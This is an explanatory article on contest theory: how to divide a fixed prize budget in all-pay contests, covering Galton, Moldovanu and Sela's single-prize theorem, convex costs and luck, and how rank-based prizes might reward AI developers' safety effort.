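# Dividing a prize budget in all-pay contests, and whether AI developers should be rewarded by rank for safety effort

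## What is an all-pay contest, and what does it mean to divide a prize budget?

Contest theory is the branch of economics that studies competitions in which people or firms spend money, time or effort to win prizes. One of its oldest questions is how to divide the prize money. In 1902 the statistician Francis Galton asked how the organisers of a competition should split £100 between a larger prize for the winner and a smaller one for the runner-up, and whether the split should depend on the number of competitors.

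Galton's answer was three to one, or £75 and £25. He made each prize proportional to its winner's lead over the third-placed competitor, the best of those who win nothing. If ability follows the bell-shaped normal curve, most people are bunched in the middle and the few at the top are further apart. Pearson's *Life of Francis Galton* gives an example with 100 competitors, in which the gap between the 50th and the 51st is only a tenth of the gap between the first and the second. In a field of that size, the first is on average 0.36 standard deviations (the usual unit of spread) above the second, and the second is 0.20 above the third. The leads over third place are therefore 0.56 and 0.20, which gives a split of roughly £74 to £26.

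The number of competitors has little effect on the split. Pearson puts it at £71.90 to £28.10 for ten competitors and £74.10 to £25.90 for a thousand, and the ratio approaches three to one as the field grows. He had heard that at least one public school used a three-to-one ratio, though it was unclear how the school had arrived at it.

Galton never stated what the prizes were meant to achieve, and for this reason Moldovanu and Sela (2000), in *The Optimal Allocation of Prizes in Contests*, call his answer "somewhat arbitrary". His rule matches money to merit but treats merit as fixed. It leaves out the possibility that contestants train harder because the first prize is bigger, or give up because the second is too small. An organiser who wants prizes to change what people do needs a theory of how contestants respond to them.

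### Effort, ability and cost

An all-pay contest is a competition in which no contestant can recover the effort it spends, even if it wins nothing. A design competition for a public building is an example, because the losing architects do not get their drafting hours back. In *Strategy in contests*, Konrad finds the same structure in lawsuits, promotions, election campaigns, research and development, sport and war.

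Effort here means whatever a contestant spends to improve its chances or its place, such as hours of revision before an exam. Many all-pay contests are also rank-order tournaments, in which the prizes depend only on the order of finishing. A sprinter who wins by a hundredth of a second gets the same gold medal as one who wins by two metres. The British Longitude Act of 1714, by contrast, offered £20,000, £15,000 and £10,000 for methods of finding longitude, depending on their accuracy, so an inventor had to meet a standard rather than outrank other inventors.

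Contestants differ in how efficiently they produce effort, which contest theorists call ability. Each contestant knows its own ability and how abilities are spread across the population, but not any particular rival's ability. In Moldovanu and Sela's notation, a contestant's cost of effort *x* is *c* × γ(*x*), where *c* varies between contestants and a low *c* means high ability. For the same preparation, a student with *c* = 0.5 bears half the cost of a student with *c* = 1.

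The other part of the formula, γ, is the cost function, which describes how cost rises with effort. All contestants share it, and much of the theory depends on its shape.

- **Linear:** each further unit of effort costs the same as the last. A firm that hires testers at a fixed hourly wage pays twice as much for twice the hours.
- **Concave:** each further unit costs less. A firm that has paid to build a testing rig can put more and more products through it cheaply. If γ(*x*) is the square root of *x*, four times the effort costs only twice as much.
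- **Convex:** each further unit costs more. If γ(*x*) is *x* squared, twice the effort costs four times as much. Moldovanu and Sela's example is a prize of $20 that the economist Avinash Dixit offers to whichever student keeps clapping longest at the end of his game theory course. The tenth minute of clapping hurts a good deal more than the first.

### Winning for certain and buying a better chance

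A contest also needs a contest success function, a formula that turns everyone's efforts into each contestant's probability of winning. Corchón's *The theory of contests* gives the example of two political parties that buy advertising, where each party's chance of taking office equals its share of all the advertising. A party that spends £60 against its rival's £40 has a 60 percent chance of winning.

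This is the simplest Tullock contest, named after the economist Gordon Tullock. It works like a raffle in which more effort means more tickets, so the contestant with fewer tickets may still win. In an all-pay auction, the highest effort always wins. The party that spends £60 against £40 is certain to take office, and £41 would have been enough. Both are all-pay contests in the sense used here, because the loser also pays.

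Tullock's general formula connects the two. It raises each effort to a power before computing the shares, and a higher power makes effort more decisive. At a power of zero, effort makes no difference and the contest is a pure lottery. The party that spends £60 wins 60 percent of the time at a power of one, 69 percent at two, and 98 percent at ten. As the power grows without limit, the formula approaches the all-pay auction.

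*A Survey of Experimental Research on Contests, All-Pay Auctions and Tournaments* (Dechenaux, Kovenock and Sheremeta, 2014) treats the rank-order tournament as a third standard model alongside these two. Economists who use the term this way usually mean the model Edward Lazear and Sherwin Rosen published in 1981. *The shape of luck and competition in winner-take-all tournaments* describes it as a contest in which each contestant's output is effort plus luck, and the highest output wins a fixed prize. Below, "rank-order tournament" means any contest that pays by rank, with or without luck.

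To predict how hard contestants will try, economists look for an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no contestant can gain by changing only its own strategy. Suppose two equally able contestants enter the raffle-like Tullock contest, with a prize of £100 and a cost of £1 for each unit of effort. In equilibrium each spends £25. Each then has an even chance of the prize, worth £50, so its average gain is £25. If one raises its spending to £35 while the other still spends £25, its chance of winning rises to 58 percent, but its average gain falls to about £23. If it instead cuts its spending to £15, its average gain falls to £22.50.

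In an all-pay auction for the same £100, spending £25 each is no longer an equilibrium. A contestant who spends £26 against £25 wins for certain and makes a £74 profit. The rival would then want to spend £27, and so on, until the amounts are so large that one of them does better to spend nothing. But £1 is enough to beat a rival who spends nothing, so the amounts start rising again, and no pair of fixed amounts is stable. When both contestants know everything about each other, the equilibrium is for each to pick an amount at random between £0 and £100. On average they spend £100 between them, which is the whole value of the prize and twice what they spend in the Tullock contest.

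Moldovanu and Sela use the all-pay auction but make ability private, so contestants don't need to randomize their effort. Each contestant chooses a single effort level based on its own ability. Its rivals still cannot predict its effort, because they cannot see its ability.

### The designer's problem

The designer is whoever sets the prizes, such as a regulator, a funder or a firm. The prize budget is the fixed sum the designer divides among the ranks. In Moldovanu and Sela's basic version, there are two prizes and at least three contestants. The designer gives a share α of the budget to second place and the remaining 1 − α to first. α can range from zero to a half, since second prize may not exceed first. When α is zero, the contest is winner-take-all.

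Because the total is fixed, adding a pound to second prize means taking a pound from first. This shrinks the gap between first and second prize by two pounds and, if third prize is unchanged, widens the gap between second and third by one. These gaps matter to contestants because they determine how much better off each would be one place higher.

| Division of £100 | Gain from finishing first instead of second | Gain from finishing second instead of third |
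|---|---|---|
| £100 and £0 | £100 | £0 |
| £75 and £25 | £50 | £25 |
| £50 and £50 | £0 | £50 |

Moving £1 from first prize to second cuts the reward for beating the runner-up by £2 and raises the reward for beating the third-placed contestant by only £1. The move may still be worthwhile, because few contestants have a realistic hope of coming first and more of them might compete for second. With only two contestants, the loser collects second prize however little it does, so the move only reduces the reward for winning.

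The best division depends on the designer's goal, which Galton did not specify. Moldovanu and Sela mostly assume that the designer wants the largest expected total effort. They argue that this fits a professor who wants a whole class to learn, or a town that runs a gardening competition to improve its streets. The journal version of *The Optimal Allocation of Prizes in Contests* (Moldovanu and Sela, 2001) shows that, for this goal, a single first prize is best when costs are linear or concave, and several prizes may be best when costs are convex. A government that faces lobbyists may instead want as little effort as possible, since it may regard their effort as waste. With linear costs and at most two prizes, it should split the money equally. The two goals therefore call for opposite divisions when costs are linear, and neither calls for a three-to-one split.

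In practice, contest organisers often spread the prize money widely. The competition to design the German pavilion at Expo 2000 in Hanover offered architects seven prizes, from DM 161,000 down to DM 35,000. The total was DM 560,000, so first prize was less than 29 percent of the budget. The organisers may have had good reason to divide it this way. The architects' costs of effort may have been convex, or the organisers may have wanted something other than total effort, such as a long list of serious entries to choose from.

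### The capability contest and a safety contest

Companies that develop artificial intelligence already compete in something like an all-pay contest, because a company that loses does not get back the computing time it spent trying. Researchers commonly say that leading laboratories and states are in a race to build and deploy more capable systems, and *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) studies an idealised two-player version of that race in an experiment. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models the companies as rivals for a commercial prize, with a contest success function that gives a company better odds if it reaches advanced AI earlier.

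In this capability race, customers and investors decide, through many separate choices, how much more the leader earns than the company behind it. Nobody fixes a prize budget in advance or chooses how to divide it between first and second place.

*The strategic equivalence of rent-seeking, innovation, and patent-race games* (Baye and Hoppe, 2003) showed that, under certain conditions, several models of research races are strategically the same game as a Tullock contest, so findings about effort in one apply to the others. This is sometimes useful for thinking about AI, but it is not a result about dividing prizes. It is also not easily combined with Moldovanu and Sela's theorem, which applies to an all-pay auction, where the highest effort wins for certain. In a Tullock contest, more effort only raises the chance of winning.

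In a contest for safety, by contrast, somebody would have to choose the prizes. Developers would compete in safety effort, meaning the resources they spend on making their systems less likely to cause harm. Bornstein, Che and colleagues (2024), in *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence*, propose a version run by a regulator. The regulator would set a compliance threshold, a minimum safety level that a model must reach before its developer may deploy it. It would also give a premium, such as a tax credit or faster approval, to developers whose models are safer than those of their peers. They treat the scheme as an all-pay auction because a developer cannot recover the cost of training a model, whatever the regulator decides. The regulator would be designing a contest with a limited budget, so Galton's question applies directly.

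The same developers would compete in both contests. Gan points out that serving customers, capability research and safety research all use the same chips, so giving more chips to one leaves fewer for the others. In his illustrative baseline, a laboratory at full speed puts half of its computing power into capability research and 5 percent into safety. A regulator or funder who offered a safety prize would be trying to draw some of that computing power away from the contest for a commercial prize, whose size and division it does not control.

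## Why does one first prize maximise total effort when costs are linear or concave?

A single first prize maximises total effort because contestants differ in ability. If they had linear costs and knew they were all equally able, a single prize would do no better than most other divisions of the budget.

### Identical contestants

The economists Yasar Barut and Dan Kovenock studied this benchmark in 1998. According to Moldovanu and Sela, Barut and Kovenock showed that expected total effort is the same however the designer divides the budget among all the ranks except the last.

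To see why, suppose three equally able contestants compete for a prize budget of £100, and each unit of effort costs £1. Each contestant picks its effort at random from a range, as in the two-player auction described earlier. A contestant who picks the bottom of the range is certain to come last and win nothing, so the bottom must be zero, because anyone certain to lose would rather save the money. Picking zero therefore gives a gain of zero. Contestants only randomise between amounts that are equally good for them, so every other amount in the range must also give an average gain of zero. This means each contestant spends as much as it wins, on average. Together they win £100, so they spend an average of £100 in total.

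*The Role of the Second Prize in All-Pay Auctions* (Cohen, Lagziel and colleagues, 2023) also finds that competition among identical players drives their expected gain to zero whenever they outnumber the prizes.

The division does affect how widely each contestant's effort varies:

| Division of £100 | Median spending per contestant | Most a contestant ever spends | Average total |
|---|---|---|---|
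| £100, £0, £0 | £25.00 | £100 | £100 |
| £75, £25, £0 | £31.25 | £75 | £100 |
| £50, £50, £0 | £37.50 | £50 | £100 |

With one prize, contestants often exert little effort and occasionally exert a great deal, whereas their effort is more consistent with two equal prizes. A designer who only wants to maximise expected total effort has no reason to prefer either.

Money for last place is different because a contestant can collect it without trying. If the designer pays £40, £40 and £20, everyone is sure of at least £20 and competes only for the amount above that. Average total spending falls to £40.

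When contestants differ, the other divisions no longer all produce the same total effort. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, two strong players value first prize at 10 and second prize at 5, while a weak player values them at 4 and 2. The weak player stays out, so each strong player is sure of at least second prize, even with no effort. The strong players compete only for the difference of 5 between the prizes, and their combined effort averages 5. If the designer merged the two prizes into one worth 15 to each strong player and 6 to the weak one, the weak player would still stay out, but the strong players' combined effort would average 15.

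Everybody in that example can see who is strong, whereas Moldovanu and Sela assume that nobody can. Under their assumption, the loss from a second prize is less stark but still there.

### The equilibrium when ability is private

In their model, each of *k* contestants draws a cost parameter *c* independently from the same distribution between *m* and 1. *F*(*c*) is the probability that a given rival has a cost parameter of *c* or less. *m* is above zero because a contestant whose effort cost nothing would have no reason to limit it. The two prizes, V₁ ≥ V₂, add up to a budget of 1.

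Start with linear costs, so that effort *x* costs *c* × *x*. Suppose all rivals follow the same rule *b*(*c*), under which abler contestants exert more effort. Choosing an effort level then amounts to choosing which type of contestant to copy. A contestant who copies type *y* beats every rival whose cost parameter is above *y*. It comes first if all *k* − 1 rivals are above *y*, and second if exactly one is below. The probabilities are:

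P₁(y) = (1 − F(y))ᵏ⁻¹

P₂(y) = (k − 1) F(y) (1 − F(y))ᵏ⁻²

The contestant's expected payoff is V₁P₁(y) + V₂P₂(y) − c·b(y). For *b* to be an equilibrium, a contestant of type *c* must do best by behaving as type *c*, so the derivative of this payoff with respect to *y* must be zero at *y* = *c*. This is the first-order condition:

c·b′(c) = V₁P₁′(c) + V₂P₂′(c)

It means that the cost of a little more effort equals the value of the slightly better odds it buys. The least able type, with *c* = 1, is certain to come last, so it exerts no effort and *b*(1) = 0. Dividing the condition by *c* and adding up the changes between *c* and 1 gives the solution:

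b(c) = A(c)V₁ + B(c)V₂

A(c) = (k − 1) ∫ (1/a) (1 − F(a))ᵏ⁻² F′(a) da

B(c) = (k − 1) ∫ (1/a) (1 − F(a))ᵏ⁻³ [(k − 1)F(a) − 1] F′(a) da

Both integrals run from *a* = *c* to *a* = 1. A(c) is the amount each unit of first prize adds to the effort of a contestant of type *c*, and B(c) is the corresponding amount for second prize.

Larger departures don't benefit a contestant either. A contestant who copies the effort of a less able type has lower costs than that type, so it gains by moving back up towards its own effort level. Similarly, a contestant who copies an abler type gains by moving back down.

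### What each prize does to effort

A is positive for every type except the weakest, and it is larger for abler types. More effort always improves the chance of coming first, so a larger first prize makes every type but the weakest work harder, and the ablest increase their effort the most.

B is less simple, because more effort can reduce the chance of coming second. The ablest type never comes second because it always wins, and the weakest type never does either. The chance of second place is greatest for the type at which *F*(*c*) = 1/(*k* − 1), which is the median type when there are three contestants. Contestants less able than this type improve their chance of second place by trying harder. For abler contestants, extra effort mostly turns second places into first places, which is less worthwhile when the second prize is large. B is therefore negative for the very ablest contestants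 and positive for the rest.

*Optimal grading contests* (Goel, 2022) extends this to any number of prizes. Raising the first prize increases everyone's effort, and raising the last prize reduces it. Raising any prize in between increases effort among less productive contestants but reduces it among the most productive, who become more willing to settle for less than first place. *Multiple-Prize Contests* (Sisak, 2009), a survey of the field, also finds that a first prize always encourages effort, while later prizes have ambiguous effects.

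If a share α of the budget goes to second prize and the rest to first, a contestant's effort is A(c) + α(B(c) − A(c)). Total effort therefore rises with α if the average of B − A across all types is positive, and the designer should make second prize as large as possible. If the average is negative, the designer should offer no second prize.

### A worked example with three contestants

Moldovanu and Sela work through a case with *k* = 3, *m* = 1/2 and abilities spread evenly, so that every *c* between 1/2 and 1 is equally likely. Then F(a) = 2a − 1 and F′(a) = 2. Substituting these into the formulas gives:

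A(c) = 8 ∫ (1/a − 1) da = −8 + 8c − 8 ln c

B(c) = 4 ∫ (4 − 3/a) da = 16 − 16c + 12 ln c

The table shows how hard different types work if the budget of 1 goes to a single first prize, and if the designer splits it into two equal prizes.

| Cost parameter *c* | Effort with one prize | Effort with two equal prizes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (ablest) | 1.55 | 0.61 |
| 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.58 |
| 0.75 (median) | 0.30 | 0.42 |
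| 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| 1.00 (least able) | 0 | 0 |

Effort under one prize and effort under two equal prizes cross at *c* ≈ 0.686, so about 63 percent of types would work harder if the designer split the budget equally. But the other 37 percent would cut their effort by more in total than the 63 percent would raise theirs.

The averages are easy to check. Across the types, the average of *c* is 3/4 and the average of ln *c* is ln 2 − 1, or about −0.307. So:

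- The average of A is −8 + 6 − 8(ln 2 − 1) = 6 − 8 ln 2 ≈ 0.455.
- The average of B is 16 − 12 + 12(ln 2 − 1) = 12 ln 2 − 8 ≈ 0.318.
- The average of B − A is 20 ln 2 − 14 ≈ −0.137.

With one prize, expected total effort is three times the average of A, which is 18 − 24 ln 2 ≈ 1.36. With two equal prizes, it is three times the average of (A + B)/2, which is 6 ln 2 − 3 ≈ 1.16. Splitting the budget equally reduces total effort by about 15 percent. Galton's three-to-one split would give about 1.26, halfway between the two.

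The average of B is positive in this contest, so adding new money for a second prize, with the first prize unchanged, would increase total effort. The same money would increase effort more if it were added to the first prize.

Total effort can exceed the budget of 1 because a unit of effort costs most contestants much less than 1. Their total spending is always below the budget. With one prize, they spend 0.84 on average and keep 0.16 as profit, whereas identical contestants would keep nothing. With two equal prizes, they spend 0.79, which is only about 6 percent less. Most of the 15 percent loss in effort occurs because more of the spending comes from less able contestants, who get less effort for their money.

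In the example, the designer also gives up effort from weaker contestants. With one prize, a contestant with *c* = 0.9 does almost nothing, and the total is higher only because the ablest work so hard. Moldovanu and Sela imagine an exam in which the top student gets an A and everyone else fails, and they expect that "most students will not bother to learn at all". With linear costs the outcome is less extreme, though the weaker students come close to it.

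### Why the result holds for every distribution of ability

Moldovanu and Sela proved that, with linear costs, a single first prize is best for every ability distribution *F* their model allows, even if most contestants are middling or weak. Amihai Glazer and Refael Hassin had shown in 1988 that a single first prize is best when ability follows a uniform distribution.

Their proof starts from the factor 1/*a* in the formulas for A and B, the only place where contestants' costs enter directly. If this factor were the same for everyone, the average of B − A would be zero for any distribution. This matches the benchmark, in which the split between first and second prize makes no difference. But 1/*a* is larger for abler contestants, because a given amount of spending gets more effort out of them. It therefore gives extra weight to the top of the ability range, where moving money to second prize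 weakens the incentive to do better. The losses there outweigh the gains lower down, so the average becomes negative. Goel uses a similar weighting argument to show that a unit of first prize produces more effort than a unit of any lower prize.

Yoon (2014), in *On the Optimal Allocation of Prizes in Contests*, found a shorter proof, which also handles any number of prizes at once. He describes contestants by how much they value a prize relative to their cost of effort. In Moldovanu and Sela's terms this is *v* = 1/*c*, the amount of effort a contestant would be willing to exert for a certain prize of 1. Let μ₂ be the expected value of the second-highest *v* among the contestants, μ₃ that of the third-highest, and so on. Expected total effort is then:

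(V₁ − V₂) μ₂ + 2(V₂ − V₃) μ₃ + 3(V₃ − V₄) μ₄ + …

The sum stops at the gap between the last two ranks, so if the last rank gets nothing, the weights (V₁ − V₂), 2(V₂ − V₃) and so on add up to the whole budget. Total effort is then a weighted average of μ₂, μ₃ and the rest. Since μ₂ is the largest of these, the designer maximises total effort by putting all the weight on it, which means giving the whole budget to first place.

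In the three-contestant example, a single prize yields total effort equal to the expected second-highest *v*, 1.36. Two equal prizes yield the expected third-highest, 1.16. Both totals match those given earlier. In ordinary auctions, too, the strongest losing bidder determines how much the winners have to pay. Here the strongest loser is the second-ablest contestant when there is one prize, but only the third-ablest when there are two equal prizes.

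The benchmark also follows from the formula. As contestants become more alike, μ₂, μ₃ and the rest converge, so the way the designer divides the money among the ranks above the last matters less.

For the same reason, the advantage of a single prize can be small. Suppose ten contestants instead of three draw their costs from the same range. Yoon's formula gives a total effort of about 1.71 with one prize and 1.59 with two equal prizes, a loss of 7 percent instead of 15. In a larger field, the second and third most able contestants are usually closer in ability. A designer with another reason to give a second prize would want to know how much it would reduce total effort, as well as which division the theorem shows is best.

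Making prizes more unequal does not always increase effort. Goel shows that for some distributions, moving money from a lower middle prize to a higher one reduces total effort. If the rules cap the first prize, a designer who has reached the cap might do best to divide the rest equally among all the middle ranks, instead of giving as much as possible to second place. In *The effect of competition in contests*, Baranski and Goel (2024) study contestants with a finite number of possible ability levels and also find that more unequal prizes may encourage or deter effort, depending on how common efficient contestants are. A single first prize still maximises total effort in their model when costs are linear or concave, so that result doesn't depend on ability varying continuously.

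Moldovanu and Sela make a stronger claim for linear costs. They state that a single first prize with a well-chosen entry fee produces at least as much expected effort as any other scheme contestants would willingly join.

### Why concave costs strengthen the result

When costs aren't linear, contestants still reason about their chances in the same way. The first-order condition now gives γ(b(c)) = A(c)V₁ + B(c)V₂, where γ is the cost function. To find effort, the designer calculates the right-hand side as before and applies the inverse of γ.

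With concave costs, each extra unit of effort is easier than the last, so contestants who already do a lot respond more strongly to a change in incentive. These are the most able contestants, and they cut their effort sharply when a second prize weakens their incentive. A second prize gives weaker contestants more reason to try, but they add little effort because they are still at the early stage, where extra effort is hard.

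Suppose γ(*x*) is the square root of *x*, so that each contestant's effort is the square of its effort in the linear case. In the three-contestant example, the most able type's effort falls from 2.39 with one prize to 0.38 with two equal prizes. A contestant with *c* = 0.9 raises its effort from about 0.002 to 0.036, a large proportional increase that adds almost nothing to the total. Expected total effort falls by 54 percent, from 1.21 to 0.55.

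The general proof follows the same logic. When costs are linear, the average of B − A is negative. Concave costs give more weight to the top of the ability range, where B − A is negative, and less weight to where it is positive, so the sum stays negative. Convex costs shift the weights the other way, so several prizes can be optimal.

### The assumptions behind the theorem

The theorem also assumes that contestants are risk neutral, meaning they care only about their average gain and would accept a one-in-ten chance of £100 as readily as a certain £10. Moldovanu and Sela conjecture, but don't prove, that several prizes would be optimal if contestants were risk averse enough.

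Loss aversion, where a disappointing result hurts more than an equally large success pleases, is a related complication. Ryvkin and Wu (2026), in *Robust prizes in all-pay contests with loss aversion*, study identical contestants with convex costs whose exact form the designer doesn't know. The safest scheme pays everyone except the last-placed contestant equally, and if loss aversion is strong enough, it gives last place a prize too. Loss aversion accounts only for the last-place prize, since earlier work had already found equal prizes for everyone else optimal when identical contestants have convex costs.

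Moldovanu and Sela also assume that contestants draw their abilities independently from the same distribution. They acknowledge that independence is a problem in some models where contestants decide whether to enter. The theorem doesn't cover a contest with a known favourite, because the equilibrium above relies on every contestant using the same rule for turning ability into effort, and one known to be stronger would generally use a different rule. All contestants must also value the prizes in the same proportion. Cohen and colleagues show that when they don't, a contestant who cares less about first prize but more about second can be the only one who expects to gain.

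The derivation also assumes that the designer ranks effort without error, so a contestant comes first exactly when all its rivals are less able. If luck or faulty measurement can change the order, P₁ and P₂ must include the chance of a mistake, and the formulas for A and B no longer apply.

Finally, the designer must want the largest expected total, with effort from the weakest contestant counting as much as effort from the strongest. In the three-contestant example, a single first prize produces a higher total than two equal prizes because the most able 37 percent of types work harder, while everyone else does less. A designer who needed a reasonable effort from every contestant could sensibly choose two equal prizes and accept the lower total.

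## When is it better to give several prizes?

A designer may need several prizes to maximise total effort if effort costs are convex. Luck, dropping out, risk aversion and minimum standards can also change the best division, but they don't always favour more prizes.

### Convex costs

In the earlier example, three contestants had cost parameters equally likely to fall anywhere between 1/2 and 1. Suppose that effort *x* now costs *c* × *x*². The chances of winning work as before, so a contestant of type *c* still has an incentive of A(c)V₁ + B(c)V₂. With linear costs, the contestant's effort equalled this incentive. Now it equals the square root of the incentive, so doubling effort takes four times the incentive.

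This makes a single prize wasteful. Most of the incentive goes to the strongest contestants, who already work so hard that doing a little more is very hard. Weaker contestants get almost no incentive, even though they could easily do a little more.

Moldovanu and Sela turn this into an exact condition. Suppose the designer starts with a single prize and moves a tiny share of the budget to second place. The incentive of type *c* changes in proportion to B(c) − A(c). To get the change in effort, multiply by g′(A(c)), where g is the inverse of the cost function γ and g′ is the extra effort that a little more incentive produces. With convex costs, two prizes are better than one if and only if the average effect across all types is positive:

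∫ (B(c) − A(c)) g′(A(c)) F′(c) dc > 0

The integral runs from *m* to 1. Checking the first tiny transfer is enough, because each further transfer adds less effort than the one before, so if the first doesn't help, a larger one won't either.

In the example, g′(A(c)) is about 2.4 for a contestant with *c* = 0.9 and 0.4 for the most able type, so the same extra incentive produces about six times as much additional effort from the weaker contestant. When costs were linear, every type had the same weight and the average of B − A was −0.137. Weighted by g′(A(c)), the average is +0.19, so a second prize increases total effort.

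The best split gives about 0.63 of the budget to first place and 0.37 to second:

| Cost parameter *c* | Effort with one prize | Effort with prizes of 0.63 and 0.37 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (ablest) | 1.24 | 0.93 |
| 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| 0.75 (median) | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| 0.90 | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| 1.00 (least able) | 0 | 0 |

Expected total effort rises from 1.72 to 1.79, a gain of only 4 percent. Two equal prizes give 1.78, and so does Galton's three-to-one split. In this example, having a second prize matters more than getting its size exactly right.

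Slightly convex costs aren't enough to make several prizes better. If the cost of effort *x* is *c* times *x* to some power, a single prize remains best in this example until the power reaches about 1.3. When costs are convex enough and the designer can give more than two prizes, the best division may have a different prize for every rank except the last.

### Why an entry fee doesn't replace the second prize

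A second prize works by getting more effort from middling and weak contestants. An entry fee would keep the weakest out, so one might expect it to make the second prize pointless.

Moldovanu and Sela checked this in the same example. With a single prize and an entry fee of *E*, contestants with *c* above 1 − √*E*/2 stay out, so a fee of 0.04 excludes everyone with *c* above 0.9. Those who enter also work less, because the fee uses up part of what they were willing to spend. The median type's effort falls from 0.55 to 0.51.

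They found that the designer does worse as the fee rises, so the best fee is zero. Two prizes without a fee do better than one prize without a fee, and therefore better than one prize with any fee. When costs are convex, the contestants excluded by a fee are the ones who can most easily add effort, which is also why a second prize helps.

### Ability gaps and the size of the field

Moldovanu and Sela's condition compares one prize with two. In *Optimal contests with incomplete information and convex effort costs*, Zhang (2024) asks when a single prize is better than every other implementable mechanism, meaning any scheme that contestants would willingly join and in which none of them gains by acting as if their ability were different.

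Zhang first shows that no such scheme produces more total effort than a well-designed contest. How much of the budget each type can expect to win determines the average cost of that type's effort. With convex costs, a contestant produces the most effort for a given average cost by always exerting the same amount. In a contest, each contestant does this because it chooses its effort before it knows how the others have done.

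Zhang describes a contestant by θ, the value it places on a prize relative to its cost of effort, so that a high θ means high ability. Let *F* be the distribution of θ, *f* its density, and *a*(θ) the effort of type θ under a single prize. The condition uses the following function:

J(θ) = θ / γ′(a(θ)) − (1 / f(θ)) ∫ f(s) / γ′(a(s)) ds

The integral runs from θ to 1, the highest type. The first term is the extra effort type θ would exert if it could expect a slightly larger share of the budget. The second is the effort the designer would lose from abler types, who would be more tempted to exert only as much effort as type θ. If J never falls as θ rises, shifting money towards abler contestants always helps the designer, so a single prize is best. If J falls anywhere, the designer can do better by dividing the budget into several prizes.

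With linear costs, J(θ) becomes θ − (1 − F(θ))/f(θ), which falls over part of the range for some distributions of ability. In those cases, a single prize is still the best fixed division, but a scheme whose prizes depend on how hard contestants worked can do better. Moldovanu and Sela's stronger claim, that with linear costs a single prize and a well-chosen fee do at least as well as any other scheme, therefore also needs a condition that rules out such distributions.

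In Zhang's example with quadratic costs and values of θ spread evenly between 0 and 1, a single prize is best with up to four contestants. Beyond four, the best number of prizes rises by one with each additional contestant.

| Contestants | Best division of £100 | Total effort with the best division | Total effort with one prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | £100 | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| 5 | £80, £20 | 1.29 | 1.28 |
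| 6 | £66.67, £26.67, £6.67 | 1.41 | 1.37 |
| 10 | Seven prizes, from £40 down to 48p | 1.83 | 1.58 |
| 100 | 97 prizes, the largest of them £4 | 5.77 | 1.95 |

If the prize budget is 1, a single prize keeps total effort below 2, however many contestants enter. With the best division of the budget, total effort keeps growing as more contestants enter. A large field lets the designer collect a little effort, which is easy to give, from each of many people, but a single prize gives most of them no reason to try.

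Moldovanu and Sela found two prizes best for three contestants with quadratic costs, while Zhang finds one prize best, because ability varies more in Zhang's example. In Moldovanu and Sela's example, the most able type is twice as efficient as the least able, while in Zhang's there is no limit to the ratio. The designer gains more from concentrating incentives on the most able contestants when they are much better than the rest. Zhang proves that, with quadratic costs and evenly spread abilities, widening the range of abilities makes a single prize more likely to be best, while more convex costs make this less likely. If cost rises with effort to the power 1.25 instead of 2, a single prize is best with up to eight contestants instead of four.

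A designer who can't divide the prize, for example because it is a single contract, can get the same result with a lottery. With five contestants, the lottery would give the winner an 80 percent chance of receiving the whole prize and the runner-up a 20 percent chance.

### Very large contests

*Effort-Maximizing Contests* (Olszewski and Siegel, 2015) studies contests with a large number of entrants, such as competitions for research grants or university places. Its method also allows for publicly known differences between contestants, which Moldovanu and Sela's model excludes.

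In a very large contest, contestants can predict their final rank almost exactly from their ability, so the designer can aim a prize at a particular part of the ability range. As in smaller contests, this increases effort in that part of the range but reduces effort from more able contestants.

Olszewski and Siegel find that convex costs call for many prizes of different sizes. If the first bit of effort costs almost nothing, nearly everyone should get a prize. For example, when effort equals the square root of the incentive, someone who would otherwise do nothing produces 0.1 units of effort for an incentive of 0.01. A tiny prize near the bottom can therefore produce more effort than adding the same money to a prize near the top.

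Even when nearly everyone gets a prize, the prizes can be very unequal. With quadratic costs and evenly spread abilities, each contestant's optimal prize is four times the average prize, multiplied by the cube of their percentile written as a fraction. If the average prize is £100, the top contestant gets about £400, the median contestant £50, and someone at the 10th percentile £0.40. The bottom half of the field shares about 6 percent of the money.

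### When everyone knows that all contestants are equally able

When costs are convex, the case for sharing the budget among several prizes is stronger if contestants are identical and know it. *Turning Up the Heat* (Fang, Noe and Strack, 2020) shows that making the prizes more unequal always discourages effort in this case. *Choosing your own luck* extends this model to contestants who also choose how much risk to take, and adds that more unequal prizes raise expected effort when costs are concave.

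As in the earlier benchmark of three identical contestants, dividing £100 differently between the top two places changes how much each contestant's spending varies, but not the average total spending. With linear costs this variation doesn't affect average effort, but with convex costs it lowers it. Suppose effort *x* costs £*x*². A contestant who spends £50 every time produces about 7.1 units of effort, while one who spends £100 half the time and nothing otherwise averages only 5.

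| Division of £100 | Average total spending | Average total effort |
|---|---|---|
| £100, £0, £0 | £100 | 15.0 |
| £75, £25, £0 | £100 | 16.1 |
| £50, £50, £0 | £100 | 16.7 |

The best division gives equal prizes to everyone except the last-placed contestant, which amounts to a penalty for coming last. Fang and colleagues conclude that softer grading curves in schools and less competitive promotion systems in firms can both reduce inequality and increase output.

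This conclusion is stronger than Zhang's because the contestants are identical. When abilities differ, a single prize has the advantage of getting more effort from the people who produce it most efficiently. Identical contestants remove that advantage, so the designer has no reason to favour a single prize and only needs to consider the waste from uneven effort.

### When luck affects the ranking

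In the contests so far, the hardest-working contestant has always come first. In Lazear and Rosen's 1981 model, luck also affects output, and output is all the designer sees. Two equally good salespeople may work the same hours, but one happens to meet a customer who is about to place a large order. Lazear and Rosen worked out the best pair of prizes for two workers and compared it with paying them per unit produced.

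*Tournament Rewards and Heavy Tails* (Drugov and Ryvkin, 2018) uses the same kind of model to divide a fixed budget among any number of identical contestants. In equilibrium, everyone chooses the same effort, so the final ranking depends only on luck. Contestants still try, because working a little harder than the rest would move them ahead of anyone who was only slightly luckier. Incentives are therefore strongest between adjacent ranks where close finishes are common, and the designer should put the gap between prizes there.

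The place to put it depends on the hazard rate of luck. If *f*(*x*) is the density of luck at *x*, and 1 − *F*(*x*) is the probability of being luckier than *x*, the hazard rate is:

h(x) = f(x) / (1 − F(x))

The hazard rate at *x* measures how many of the contestants whose luck is at least *x* are bunched close to *x*. When it is high, many of them have barely more luck than *x*, so a little more effort could change the order.

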